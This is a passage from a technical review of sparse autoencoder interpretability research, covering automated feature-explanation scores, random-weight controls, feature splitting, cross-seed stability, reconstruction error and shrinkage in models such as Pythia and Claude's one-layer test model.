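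Bricken and colleagues had Anthropic's model Claude 2 write a short explanation of each feature from 49 short examples, each labelled with the feature's strength on a scale from 0 to 9. The examples came from every strength interval and from random text, and some showed the tokens that activate the feature most strongly in other contexts. Claude also received the tokens whose logits the feature raises and lowers most. In a fresh session, it used only its explanation to predict the feature's strength on every token of 60 new examples, about 540 predictions in all. Features scored significantly higher than neurons on the rank correlation between predicted and actual strengths.

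This result depends on the mix of examples. A feature is active on so few tokens that a random sample would rarely include one of them, so the researchers deliberately added examples in which it was active. When they reweighted the results to match ordinary text, the scores of many features fell very close to zero, while neurons were less affected. To see why, suppose a feature is active on one token in 10,000, and an explanation picks out every one of those tokens but also wrongly picks out 1% of the others. It then produces about 100 false alarms for each correct prediction, and the correlation drops to about 0.1. The unweighted scores therefore show that Claude's explanations help to tell stronger activations from weaker ones in a chosen set, but not that they would predict the features well on ordinary text.

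A second test measured how well the explanations predicted each feature's effect on the output. For each feature, Claude saw 100 tokens, half chosen at random and half ranked 10th to 60th by how strongly the feature promoted them. Using only the explanation, it had to say whether each token would plausibly come next after the feature was active. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons (medians 74% and 53%), where guessing would give 50%. This test avoids the problem of rare activations and relies on output weights that the autoencoder had no access to. An accuracy of 74% still leaves much of a feature's effect unexplained, though some of the errors may come from Claude rather than the explanations, and the score does not separate the two. High scores on predicted activations are easier to get, because a feature that is active on a single token is trivial to explain,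 and such features are common even in a model with randomly shuffled weights.

### Automated scores in Pythia-70M

Cunningham and colleagues had GPT-4 explain each feature from five strongly activating fragments of text, each 64 tokens long. GPT-3.5 then used the explanation to predict the feature's strength on five other strongly activating fragments and five random ones. The correlation between predicted and actual strengths was the feature's score. They printed the results for the first five features in one dictionary, whose order is arbitrary, so these are not hand-picked:

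| GPT-4's explanation, shortened | Score |
|---|---|
| Parts of names, especially last names | 0.33 |
| Actions performed by a subject or object | −0.11 |
| The letter W and words beginning with it | 0.55 |
| The number 5, and more weakly personal names and some nouns | 0.57 |
| Legal terms and court cases | 0.19 |

The highest-scoring feature has two unrelated meanings. GPT-4 described both, and the description predicted the activations well. The score measures how well a description predicts a feature's activations, so a polysemantic feature can score well if the description covers everything it responds to.

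For the main comparison, the researchers scored 150 features from each of several methods at every layer of the residual stream. The alternatives to the learned features were the stream's own coordinates, random directions, principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA). PCA finds perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. ICA looks for directions along which the values are as far as possible from a bell curve, which tends to pick out properties that are usually absent and occasionally strong. The learned features scored far higher than all of these in the early layers, but the advantage then shrank. By layer 4 of Pythia-70M, counting from 0, ICA was about as good, and in the final layer the learned features were barely better. The residual stream's own coordinates were no more interpretable than random directions. In the MLP blocks, where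 the coordinates are neurons, many learned features scored higher than the neurons did.

The comparison could be unfair to the alternatives, because a learned feature has a threshold and is inactive on most tokens, while a PCA direction is active on everything to one side of zero. Cunningham and colleagues tested this by limiting PCA and ICA to as many directions per token as the sparse autoencoder used, which closed only a small part of the gap. Scoring on random fragments alone lowered all the methods' results, but the learned features still scored higher than the alternatives, most clearly in the early layers. ICA had less data, about 4 million activations, because the available software was slow.

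The fading in late layers has at least two possible causes. Sparse autoencoders may work less well there, or the test may underrate good late-layer features. These features are often easiest to describe by what they make the model predict, but GPT-4 was given only the text that activated them. One feature in the last layer supports the second explanation. The output tokens it promotes most are all forms of the closing parenthesis, and the researchers traced it back to earlier features for things that come before one, such as dates and acronyms. This is only one example, though, and they did not rerun the scores with information about the output.

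Dictionaries with fewer features than the residual stream has dimensions got about the same interpretability scores as larger ones, although they reconstructed the activations less accurately. A high average score is therefore very weak evidence of how much of the activation the features capture.

### Why weak activations fit less well

In Jermyn's ratings, strong activations fitted the interpretations better than weak ones. Bricken and colleagues suggest that a learned feature may lie at a slight angle to the true feature they hoped to find. Suppose the true feature is perpendicular to a second, unrelated feature, and the encoder vector leans 20 degrees from the first towards the second. When only the true feature is present, at strength 10, the learned feature activates at 10 × cos 20°, or 9.4. When only the second is present at that strength, it activates at 10 × sin 20°, or 3.4. The strongest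 examples then all show the true feature, and the unrelated ones appear lower down. If the second feature is ten times as common, most of the tokens that activate the learned feature will not fit its interpretation. An encoder bias of −3.4 would remove those false activations, but also the correct ones at strengths below about 3.6.

Some weak activations look wrong only because the feature has been misinterpreted. One feature in the smallest dictionary seems at first to stand for "the" in mathematical text, so its activity on words like "special" and "this" looks like an error. But "the", "special" and "this" all come before noun phrases, and the feature raises the logits of words such as "denominator". Describing the feature as predicting mathematical noun phrases accounts for all of these activations.

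Each weak activation has less effect than a strong one, but weak activations can add up. In the one-layer model, a feature at strength 10 moves the logits about ten times as far as the same feature at strength 1. If you weight the Arabic feature's activations by strength, most of the total comes from Arabic script. But a feature that is active at strength 1 on 90 tokens and at strength 10 on 10 tokens gets 47% of its total strength from the weak activations.

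The same problem came up when Anthropic trained much larger dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet. In *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), a co-author of the Cunningham paper objected to naming features after their strongest examples. By Anthropic's own scoring, the median text that activated its "Golden Gate Bridge" feature was irrelevant to the bridge. By contrast, 81% of the Arabic feature's active tokens are Arabic. Someone who forces a feature to a very high strength needs only its strongest activations to match its name. But shutting a system down whenever a "code error" feature activates would cause too many false alarms, and raising the threshold would let real errors through. Another co-author replied that removing weak activations still harms the model's predictions, though less than removing strong ones. The model may therefore be using weak activations in computations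 that nobody has interpreted.

A later type of autoencoder keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features on each token and sets the rest to zero. According to *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, this makes randomly chosen examples of a feature more consistent in meaning. You would expect this improvement whether the discarded weak activations were mostly noise from the encoder or real information that was hard to put into words.

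The essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* raises a more basic objection to all of these ratings. Ranking features by how well people can explain their activations on training text assumes that each feature has a single meaning. If that assumption is false, a direction that the model really uses could still get a low score. The comparison with neurons still stands, because the team set out to find units that people can read, but readability alone is a poor guide to whether the model really uses a learned feature.

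### Changing a name with a few features

Cunningham and colleagues also tested whether a small number of learned features could control one behaviour. They used indirect object identification, in which a model has to complete text such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to". The right answer is "Bob". A second version replaces Bob with Vanessa. They wanted to know how many features they would have to copy from a run on the Vanessa version into a run on the Bob version to make the model predict "Vanessa".

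They ran Pythia-410M on the Vanessa sentence and saved the strength of every feature at layer 11 of the residual stream. Then they ran the Bob sentence up to that layer and changed the activation at each token to

x′ = x + Σ (fⱼ* − fⱼ) dⱼ

where *x* is the activation in the Bob sentence, fⱼ is the strength of feature *j* there, fⱼ* is its strength in the Vanessa sentence and dⱼ is its direction. The sum covers only the features they chose to copy. An automated search ranked the features by how much copying each one helped, averaged over 50 examples. The researchers measured success by the KL divergence between the edited model's predictions and its predictions on the Vanessa sentence, a measure of difference that is zero when the two are identical.

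Copying a fairly small number of learned features brought the predictions closer to the target than copying the same number of PCA components, and it changed the activations less. An autoencoder trained without the L1 penalty had no such advantage, so the benefit seems to come from sparsity rather than from autoencoders in general. This is better evidence about the model's behaviour than a readability score because the experiment changed the model's computation and observed the effect. But the main result covers only one layer and one narrow type of sentence. PCA is also a fairly weak baseline, and the experiment did not include ICA, which had been the strongest alternative in the readability scores. It measured how many features it took to change the name and did not test whether people could say what those features stood for.

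Copying every learned feature still does not reproduce the Vanessa sentence exactly. If the sum covers the whole dictionary, the formula becomes

x′ = x̂* + (x − x̂)

where x̂* is the reconstruction for the Vanessa sentence and x̂ the one for the Bob sentence. The edited activation combines Vanessa's reconstruction with Bob's unexplained residual. Any information about the name in that residual stays behind. PCA has no such limit, because its full set of components describes the activation completely. In the experiment, the learned features got closer to the target with few copies but then levelled off above zero, and the sparser dictionaries, which had larger reconstruction errors, levelled off higher.

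## Whether the features belong to the model

A learned feature can be easy to interpret without revealing much about the model. Activations depend on the text as well as on what the model does with it, and training the autoencoder to give sparse descriptions also shapes the features it finds. The token "the", for instance, enters a model as the same vector every time, so a dictionary could learn a clean feature for it even if the model were untrained. To help separate these influences, Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries on a model with shuffled weights and on a second trained model, and compared dictionaries of several sizes trained on the original model.

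### Shuffled weights

For the first comparison, they shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in the one-layer model, which kept the distribution of the weights but destroyed any structure learned in training. They then trained a dictionary on the shuffled model's activations. In the automated test, Claude predicts a feature's activations from an explanation it wrote earlier. The median feature from the shuffled model scored higher on this test than the median feature from the real one.

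The higher median comes from the shuffled model's many easily explained single-token features, such as those for "span", "file" and "nature". The real model's dictionary had such features too, but fewer, and they were less strictly tied to one token. Among the remaining features, the real model's scored higher. The shuffled model's remaining features scored about as well as polysemantic neurons. They were active on seemingly arbitrary parts of LaTeX or code, and the researchers could not find interpretations that made much sense.

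Human raters favoured the real model. Part of that advantage was automatic, because the rubric gives points for sensible effects on the output, and a shuffled model's output weights are random. For the same reason, Claude could only guess which tokens the shuffled model's features promote, with a median accuracy of 50%. Since the autoencoder had no access to the output weights, the 74% accuracy on the real model must reflect the model's training.

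Bricken and colleagues concluded that training creates richer structure in the activations than the text alone would. In an appendix, they added that the many single-token features in the shuffled model fit the hypothesis that dictionary learning picks up features of the dataset. Both can be true if the real model's dictionary contains some features that come from training and others that any network given the same text would produce.

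Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, extended the check to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, or used the weights saved before training began. A language model then used each feature's description to judge whether the tokens marked in a text activate that feature. Its scores for the trained and random versions of the largest model overlapped. The scores differed more for small models such as Pythia-70M, which Cunningham and colleagues had studied in 2023.

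As a control, Heap and colleagues gave the trained model a new random vector each time a token occurred, so even "the" had a different vector every time. Scores fell close to chance. A random network therefore seems to yield readable features because each token still has a consistent vector. This is mathematically plausible. If an input is a sparse sum of directions, x = Dz with *z* mostly zeros, then multiplying it by any matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which changes the directions but not the sparse strengths in *z*. A ReLU complicates this, but in small experiments the outputs of random networks were still easy to describe sparsely, sometimes easier than the inputs.

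Heap and colleagues cite the 2023 study as a case in which automated scores distinguished between the trained and random models. This is true for features that respond to more than one token, but the median score in the 2023 appendix was higher for the shuffled model.

Training changed the features in a way the scores did not reflect. In the trained Pythia models, features in deeper layers were active on a wider range of tokens, while in the random models they were still active on only one or a few. The one-layer model has no deeper layers to check for this, so the best evidence that its features belong to it is still that they affect the output in sensible ways.

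### Dictionaries with random parts

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) randomised parts of the autoencoder rather than the language model. Its main tests used autoencoders with 73,728 features, trained on Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google. One version kept every feature's direction fixed at its random starting value, and another did the same with the encoder vectors. A "soft-frozen" version let each direction move, but kept its cosine similarity to the starting direction at 0.8 or above, which allows a turn of up to about 37 degrees. The soft-frozen dictionaries scored 0.87 on automated readability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones and 0.5 for guessing.

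Shi and colleagues describe these directions as barely moving from their random start, but the restriction still allows substantial movement. If a direction starts perpendicular to a target, turning it 37 degrees towards the target gives 0.8 times the start plus 0.6 times the target, which has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the target. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, nearly every random direction is almost perpendicular to any given target, so training can bring a direction that close to the target from almost any random start.

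The encoder was also free to learn, and it alone determines when a feature is active, which is all the readability test measures. In a harsher test that fixed the encoder vectors but let the dictionary learn its thresholds and directions, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7. Fixing the directions completely also made the reconstructions worse, which accounted for 58% of the activations' variance, compared with 79% for the soft-frozen version and 85% for ordinary training.

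The near-tie still shows that a high average score is weak evidence that the directions are right, and a test on artificial data shows the same. Korznikov and colleagues built activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with some features far more common than others. Three of the four designs they tried recovered only 7 to 9% of the directions, almost all of them for the most common features, even though the reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variance. The fourth, which uses a fixed number of features for each activation, recovered 43%. None of the four was the 2023 design, and the problem was harder than in earlier tests on artificial data, which typically had about two features per dimension. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not as a rejection of the method.

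Learned directions differ more clearly from random ones when both are used to change the model's behaviour. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) trained dictionaries on GPT-2 Small's activations from sentences like the one about Alice and Bob. They then tested whether changing two, four or six features could make the model act as if it had read a different name or a different order of names. Dictionaries with fixed random directions did much worse than those with learned directions.

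However, the random-direction dictionaries did about as well as ordinary dictionaries trained on general web text, which are closer to those of 2023. The comparison is uneven, because the random-direction dictionaries' encoders were trained on exactly these sentences, while the general dictionaries had to cover every kind of text. Even so, a dictionary trained on general text can give poor control over a particular behaviour. With the general dictionaries, it often took changes to 32 or more features to produce a clear effect.

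Korznikov and colleagues' editing test supports this more than their headline figures suggest. They tried to change facts, such as the country a city is in, without changing related ones. Dictionaries with completely fixed directions scored 0.57 to 0.62, while ordinarily trained ones scored 0.72 to 0.74. Only the soft-frozen dictionaries did about as well as the ordinarily trained ones.

### A second model

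Bricken and colleagues also trained a second one-layer transformer on the same dataset from a different random start, then trained a separate dictionary on its activations. For each feature in the main dictionary, they found the feature in the new one whose activations correlated best with its own over 41 million tokens. The median of these best correlations was 0.72. The same search between the two models' neurons gave a median of 0.46. The Arabic, DNA and base64 features had matches with correlations of 0.91, 0.92 and 0.85. Part of the gap between features and neurons may arise because each feature had eight times as many candidate matches as each neuron.

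If a feature has a match in another model, it is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. It could still come from the text or the method, because both models were trained on the same dataset and both dictionaries were made by the same procedure. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure might consistently produce the same artefact. Nanda may have found such an artefact. In a comment published with their paper, he reported that the direction shared by his very rare features reappeared with other random seeds. He took this as a sign that the direction reflected something true about the model, but could not work out what it meant.

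Comparing the features' effects on the output is a stricter test, and at first they seem to match much less well. The two Arabic features' effects on the logits had a correlation of only 0.23. In the most extreme case, two features' activations had a correlation of 0.98, but their effects were negatively correlated. Both are active on "pone", an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE in citation codes such as "@pone.0082392", and both strongly promote the full stop that follows. Their effects differ only on tokens that were unlikely to come next anyway. To give those tokens less weight, the researchers multiplied each feature's activation by its effect on the token that actually came next. Features with similar activations usually had similar products. Some of this similarity arises because the activation is part of the product, but the result does suggest that matching features help to predict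 the same tokens.

Similar units had also appeared in models that differed more. Anthropic's one-layer SoLU models, trained on somewhat different data, contained neurons for base64, hexadecimal numbers and text in capitals.

### The same model from different seeds

Two models may have different true features, so an imperfect match between their dictionaries is hard to interpret. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, avoided this problem by training several dictionaries on one model, with the same data in the same order, and changing only the autoencoder's random starting weights. They paired the features of two dictionaries to make the average similarity as high as possible, and counted a pair as shared if its encoder vectors and its decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

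Two dictionaries for Pythia-160M, each with about 32,000 features, shared 42% of them. For Llama 3 8B, a larger model from Meta, dictionaries of about 131,000 features shared only 30%. When nine dictionaries for the Pythia model were compared, about 35% of the features in each had no match in any of the others. Many of the unmatched features were readable. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87. Its nearest partner in the other dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10, so anyone who had trained only that dictionary would have missed the feature.

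These dictionaries used a later design that keeps a fixed number of features on each token. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with the ReLU and L1 penalty of 2023, and earlier work on GPT-2 with smaller dictionaries had found that more than 90% of features were shared. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) compared several designs on GPT-2 with dictionaries of 16,384 features. With the L1 penalty, 76 to 81% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and fewer than 1% almost never did. With a fixed 64 features per token, those shares were 52% and 10%. At about the same sparsity, though, the L1 dictionary accounted for 83% of the variance and the fixed-number dictionary for 89%. The dictionaries of 2023 therefore probably have more repeatable features than many later ones, but also a larger unexplained residual.

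Features that fail to reappear from one run to the next matter less to the model's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of features from the reconstructions, and removing stable ones did far more damage than removing four times as many unstable ones. But the unstable features were more than noise, because their directions spanned much the same part of the activation space in every run. A position on a map can be given by its distances north and east or by its distances northeast and southeast, and nothing in the position favours either description. If a model spreads some information over a plane in this way, each run may pick its own directions within it. This happened with artificial data containing 100 known features. Dictionaries found the 80 with unrelated directions again in nearly every run, but features for the other 20, which lay in a shared plane, reappeared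 only about a quarter of the time.

Measuring stability can also show differences that don't appear in readability scores. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights, few features were stable across runs, though the automated scores could still be high. Using the same text was not enough to reproduce the same directions in that experiment, so features that recur across runs in a trained model are stronger evidence that they belong to the model.

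### One base64 feature becomes three

Finding the same features repeatedly at one dictionary size does not show that they would appear at other sizes. Bricken and colleagues' dictionary of 512 features had a single feature for base64, which seemed to be active on every token of base64 text. Their dictionary of 4,096 features had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more. They call this feature splitting.

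The three features in the middle dictionary make distinctions that matter for prediction. One responds more to letters and another to digits. The tokenizer merges neighbouring digits into one token, so a single digit in base64 is never followed by another digit, and the digit feature gives much less support to digits as the next token. The third feature responds to base64 that encodes ordinary ASCII text. It puzzled the researchers until they noticed that it responded to "ICAgICAg", which decodes to six spaces.

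Splitting also explains some odd features in small dictionaries. One seemed to be active on every word starting with the token "P", even though the model could make the same predictions without its MLP block. In larger dictionaries, many features replaced it, each active on "P" in a different context and with different effects on the output. Similarly, one dictionary had over a hundred features that responded mainly to "the". From one dictionary size to the next, some features split while others merged, so they did not form a simple tree.

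Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return an ideal set of true features, many of them tightly clustered in similar directions. A smaller dictionary would cover each cluster with a few broader features, so choosing the wrong number of features would do little harm. They also considered that the model might represent some things as a continuous range, in which case there may be no correct number of features and splitting could go on indefinitely.

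### Whether a complete list exists

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether sparse autoencoders find a canonical set of features, meaning one that is unique, complete, and made of parts that cannot be divided further. Using GPT-2 dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features, they moved features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. A feature that lowers the error adds information the smaller dictionary lacked, while one that raises it mostly repeats what was already there.

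Larger dictionaries contained both finer versions of a smaller dictionary's features and features it lacked. Of the 1,536 features in one dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in a dictionary half the size, among them a feature for the phrase "make sure". The smaller dictionary reconstructed activations much less well where that feature was active. Small dictionaries therefore leave some things out, rather than just describing everything more coarsely as the map comparison suggests.

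Making the dictionary larger fills such gaps but can create features that combine several properties. Suppose a model represents colour and shape separately, with three values of each. Six features, two active at a time, describe every case. But the L1 penalty favours a single "blue square" feature over separate "blue" and "square" features, just as it favoured the slanted direction in the earlier two-dimensional example. A dictionary with nine features may therefore learn all nine combinations, even though the model uses only six features.

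Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the 49,152 feature directions of a large dictionary to look for features that combine others. It expressed each direction as a sum of about four of its own entries on average. The sum for Albert Einstein included entries for scientists, famous people, Germany and words beginning with a capital E. A language model given only descriptions of a feature's entries picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

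That is good evidence that the directions have readable parts, but weaker evidence that the model builds them from those parts. The second autoencoder accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions. Related features may also have overlapping directions because they lead to similar predictions, as Bricken and colleagues had suggested. A combined feature for "the" in physics could be useful to the model itself. With separate features for "the" and physics, the model could only add their effects on the logits, while a combined feature can favour words such as "gauge" and "Lagrangian" more sharply. Bricken and colleagues thought the L1 penalty might be exaggerating such combinations, but that the model probably did use some of them.

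Not every split reveals a useful distinction. In the sentences about two names, the order of the names matters, and only two orders are possible. Makelov and colleagues found that their dictionaries tended to divide such two-way properties among many features with no clear interpretation.

Leask and colleagues found no dictionary size that avoided both missing features and features that combine others. They recommend trying several sizes and choosing one to suit the task. The single base64 feature in the smallest dictionary may be enough to detect base64, but explaining why the model expects a letter after a lone digit requires a dictionary in which that feature has split.

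## Reconstruction error and what causes it

Larger dictionaries capture some of what smaller ones miss, but no dictionary from 2023 reproduced the activations exactly. Every token leaves an unexplained residual, x − x̂, which is the activation minus its reconstruction. Some of this error comes from the training method, and some may come from the model. Later autoencoders help separate the two sources because most were built to fix a particular fault in the 2023 design.

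### From residuals to a percentage

Researchers rarely look at residuals one at a time. They average them over many tokens, and the averages depend on choices that are easy to overlook. Suppose that activations had only two numbers each and that a dictionary contained a horizontal feature (1, 0) and a vertical feature (0, 1). Four tokens might give these results:

| Activation | Reconstruction | Unexplained residual | Squared length of residual | Active features |
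|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 2) | (3.2, 1.4) | (0.8, 0.6) | 1.00 | 2 |
| (0, 2) | (0, 1.4) | (0, 0.6) | 0.36 | 1 |
| (2, 4) | (1.6, 3.8) | (0.4, 0.2) | 0.20 | 2 |
| (2, 0) | (1.8, 0) | (0.2, 0) | 0.04 | 1 |

The squared lengths of the residuals average 0.4. Each activation has two entries, so the mean squared error is 0.4 / 2, or 0.2. The fraction of variance unexplained compares the 0.4 with the average squared error of always guessing the mean activation, here (2, 2). All four activations lie at distance 2 from the mean, so that error is 4, and the dictionary leaves 0.4 / 4, or 10%, of the variance unexplained. L0, the average number of active features, is 1.5.

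The first token alone accounts for more than 60% of the total error, which the 10% figure doesn't show. That percentage also depends on the baseline. The squared lengths of the activations average 12, so the same residuals are only 3.3% of the error from guessing zero. Papers also scale activations differently. OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* rescales every activation to length 1 before measuring anything. Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, report plain mean squared errors for Pythia-70M, which rise from 0.016 after the first layer to 0.117 after the last. You can't tell from these figures which layer's reconstruction is worse without knowing how much the activations vary at each layer.

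### Sparsity against accuracy

An autoencoder can always lower its error by using more features. After the ReLU, the neuron values of the one-layer model are never negative, so a dictionary made of the 512 neuron axes would reconstruct every activation perfectly. But its features would be the same polysemantic neurons that researchers wanted to replace. As *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* points out, a dictionary of unlimited size could hold a direction for every possible activation and reconstruct each one perfectly with a single feature, without revealing any structure.

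Useful dictionaries lie somewhere between these extremes, but the error does not show where. If every activation were a sum of 20 features, you might expect the error to fall steeply until L0 reached 20 and then level off. Cunningham and colleagues' smooth curve for the first MLP layer has no such knee. This is only weak evidence against a single right decomposition, because the knee would also disappear if some tokens contained 5 true features and others 50, or if the encoder often picked the wrong features. Cunningham and colleagues said that confirming that there is no single right decomposition would take many more experiments.

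Bricken and colleagues tried an information measure that combines sparsity and error, but it was not a reliable guide to quality either. On real activations, it could favour runs with hundreds of active features per token over much sparser runs, because the less sparse runs had low error. They found no other single number that tracked quality.

One weakness of L0 is that it counts a feature at strength 0.001 as much as one at strength 10. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) note in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* that autoencoders of the 2023 type tend to have many barely active features, which raise L0 but add little to the reconstruction. Removing these features after training might therefore close part of the gap between the 2023 design and its successors with very little downside.

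### Why a large error can be harmless

Squared error counts errors in all directions equally, but some directions affect the language model's output more than others. In the one-layer model, at least 384 of the 512 dimensions of the neuron activations have no effect on the output, because the MLP block adds only 128 numbers to the residual stream. Errors along those dimensions are harmless, however large.

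Squared error can be misleading. For example, if the next step just adds the values of two neurons, a residual of (1, −1) leaves the sum unchanged, while a residual of (0.5, 0.5) changes it by 1. Yet the squared length of the first is 2 and that of the second is 0.5, so the harmless residual has four times the squared error.

The harmless share of the error need not be three quarters, because the activations may vary mostly along the 128 dimensions that affect the output or mostly along the others, and the autoencoder may reconstruct one group better. The fraction of variance unexplained for neuron activations can therefore overstate or understate the error that reaches the output. Nanda had suggested training on the output of the MLP block, which avoids this problem, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues did so for Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B.

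No dimension of the residual stream is inert for this reason, but errors of equal size can still have different effects there. Wright and Sharkey retrained part of their autoencoders and lowered the squared error by about 9% on average, which removed 24% of the damage to the model's predictions. Cunningham and colleagues had already proposed training autoencoders to preserve the model's output instead of its activations. In 2024, Dan Braun and colleagues developed such a method, which trains the autoencoder to reduce the difference between the model's predictions with and without the reconstruction. However, a feature's effect on the output is then no longer an independent check, because the autoencoder was trained using that effect.

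### Shrinkage

One cause of error follows directly from the loss function. Suppose that a feature has true strength *a*, that its direction is perpendicular to every other active feature, and that the autoencoder can choose any strength *f*. Leaving out the division by *n* for now, the part of the loss that depends on *f* is

(a − f)² + λf

Its slope is −2(a − f) + λ, which is zero at

f = a − λ/2

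With a = 2 and λ = 0.2, the loss is lowest at a strength of 1.9. The correct strength of 2 would give a loss of 0.40, all of it from the penalty. At 1.9, the squared error is 0.01 and the penalty is 0.38, for a total of 0.39. Training therefore favors a strength that is slightly too low, an effect called shrinkage or feature suppression.

The amount subtracted does not depend on the feature's true strength, *a*. If the amount is 0.1, a feature at 10 falls to 9.9, one at 0.2 loses half its strength, and one at 0.1 or below disappears. When the loss averages the squared error over *n* numbers, the amount becomes λn/2. Bricken and colleagues used a λ of 0.004 for their largest dictionary and had 512 numbers per activation, so a feature on its own would lose about 1.0. A feature with a true strength below that would never be active.

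To look for shrinkage in Pythia-70M, Wright and Sharkey compared the lengths of the reconstructions and the activations. After each of the first five layers, the reconstructions were on average 84 to 89% as long as the activations, while after the last layer they were almost full length. This does not prove shrinkage, because a reconstruction can also be short when the dictionary lacks a feature. For example, a dictionary with no horizontal feature reconstructs (3, 4) as (0, 4), which is 80% of the correct length even though the vertical strength is exactly right. Rajamanoharan and colleagues used a better test, calculating the single factor by which to multiply all the reconstructions to make the error as small as possible. For autoencoders with an L1 penalty, trained on the neurons of the one-layer model that Nanda had used, the factor was above 1 and grew as they raised the L1 coefficient,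 as expected from shrinkage.

The simple formula also predicts that weak features lose the largest share of their strength and that a feature's frequency makes no difference. Wright and Sharkey tested both predictions by adding an adjustable scale for each feature, retraining the dictionary without the penalty, and checking which features grew. In the layer they examined most closely, weaker features grew more, with a correlation of −0.71 between the logarithm of strength and the change in scale. But frequent features also grew more, with a correlation of 0.79, which the formula does not explain. The formula assumes that features are perpendicular, which is probably too simple for real dictionaries.

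They kept the encoder fixed because retraining it without the sparsity penalty made many more features active. This limited how much of the error they could repair, and more than 90% of the squared error remained.

### What happened when shrinkage was removed

Rajamanoharan and colleagues introduced gated autoencoders, in which one part of the encoder determines whether a feature is active and another estimates how strong it is. Both parts use the same encoder vector, but each has its own scale and bias. The L1 penalty applies only to the first part, so it does not directly push the estimated strengths down. An extra loss term trains the first part to select features that help the reconstruction.

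With gated autoencoders, the best rescaling factor was about 1, so the shrinkage was gone. At many places in the models tested, they needed only half as many active features as ordinary autoencoders to preserve the model's predictions equally well. The ordinary autoencoders were given 50% more features to match the extra computation used to train the gated ones. Twelve raters who did not know which type they were looking at found the features about equally readable. They rated the gated features 0.13 higher on a scale from 0 to 2, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26.

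In a control experiment, Rajamanoharan and colleagues froze the encoder and dictionary directions of an ordinary autoencoder and let it learn a new scale and offset for each feature's strength. This removed the shrinkage but gave only a small part of the improvement from gating, so most of that improvement came from better directions. The L1 penalty seems to do more harm by distorting which features the autoencoder learns than by lowering their strengths. This fits the earlier example, where a slanted feature had a lower penalty than the pair that the model had used.

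TopK autoencoders, a later type that keeps a fixed number of features on each token, drop the penalty and minimise only squared error. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* tests for shrinkage by keeping the same features active and searching for the strengths that fit best. The strengths tended to rise in ReLU autoencoders, while in TopK autoencoders they rose and fell about equally. Even with the best strengths, the ReLU autoencoders reconstructed less accurately than the TopK ones. Two groups with different designs have therefore found that correcting the strengths is not enough. A drawback of TopK is that it uses the same number of features for a simple token as for a complicated one.

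Anthropic also tried keeping a penalty but changing its shape. *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes a penalty based on the hyperbolic tangent, which rises like the L1 penalty near zero and then flattens out. If it rises at the same rate as in the example above and flattens at strengths around 0.5, a feature with a true strength of 2 loses less than a millionth instead of 0.1. The resulting autoencoders preserved the model's predictions better at the same L0, often by a wide margin. But their features were much harder to interpret, and some were active on more than 10% of tokens. The group could not correct this and dropped the idea. The dictionary had become less useful even though both standard measures improved.

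The training recipe in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) uses the same penalty again, along with a learned threshold for each feature. Anthropic had not tested most parts of the recipe separately, so it is unclear which parts made the penalty usable.

### Dead and ultra-rare features

A dead feature adds nothing to any reconstruction, so a dictionary with many dead features is smaller than it looks. Without its dead and ultra-rare features, the main dictionary of Bricken and colleagues has 3,636 left, about seven per neuron instead of eight. This small loss probably explains little of the dictionary's error. Nanda lost far more and had only about three usable features per neuron left. Wright and Sharkey's dictionaries of 2,048 features had between 6 and 422 dead ones, depending on the layer. Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared many training runs and found few patterns as to which runs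 lost the most features.

Nanda's ultra-rare features were puzzling because they shared an encoder vector but not a direction in the dictionary. In his comment on the Bricken paper, he reported that 95% of them were active on one particular input. When he trained an autoencoder that was prevented from using the shared encoder vector, it developed another cluster of ultra-rare features that shared a different encoder vector.

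Templeton, Batson and Henighan of Anthropic proposed an explanation in February 2024. Some neurons are only weakly active on any text. The autoencoder subtracts its learned centre, b, from every activation, so the encoder receives almost the same nonzero number for these neurons each time. For example, if a neuron is nearly always at 0 and its entry in b is 0.05, the encoder nearly always receives −0.05. An encoder weight of 2 on that neuron then lowers the weighted sum by 0.1 on nearly every token, as a more negative bias would.

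A feature that has not found a useful direction adds to the penalty whenever it is active and does not help the reconstruction, so training pushes its activation down. Training does this by lowering the bias and by increasing the weights on the quiet neurons, which has the same effect. The weights on all the other neurons shrink towards zero. Useless features therefore end up with nearly the same encoder vector, while their dictionary directions still look random.

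This account would also explain why the shared vector reappeared when Nanda used a different random seed. The vector depends on which neurons are quiet, which is a fact about the language model but not a concept it represents. Useful features put similar weights on those quiet neurons but also have large weights on others. Templeton and colleagues concluded that the L1 penalty was killing features before training gave them a useful direction.

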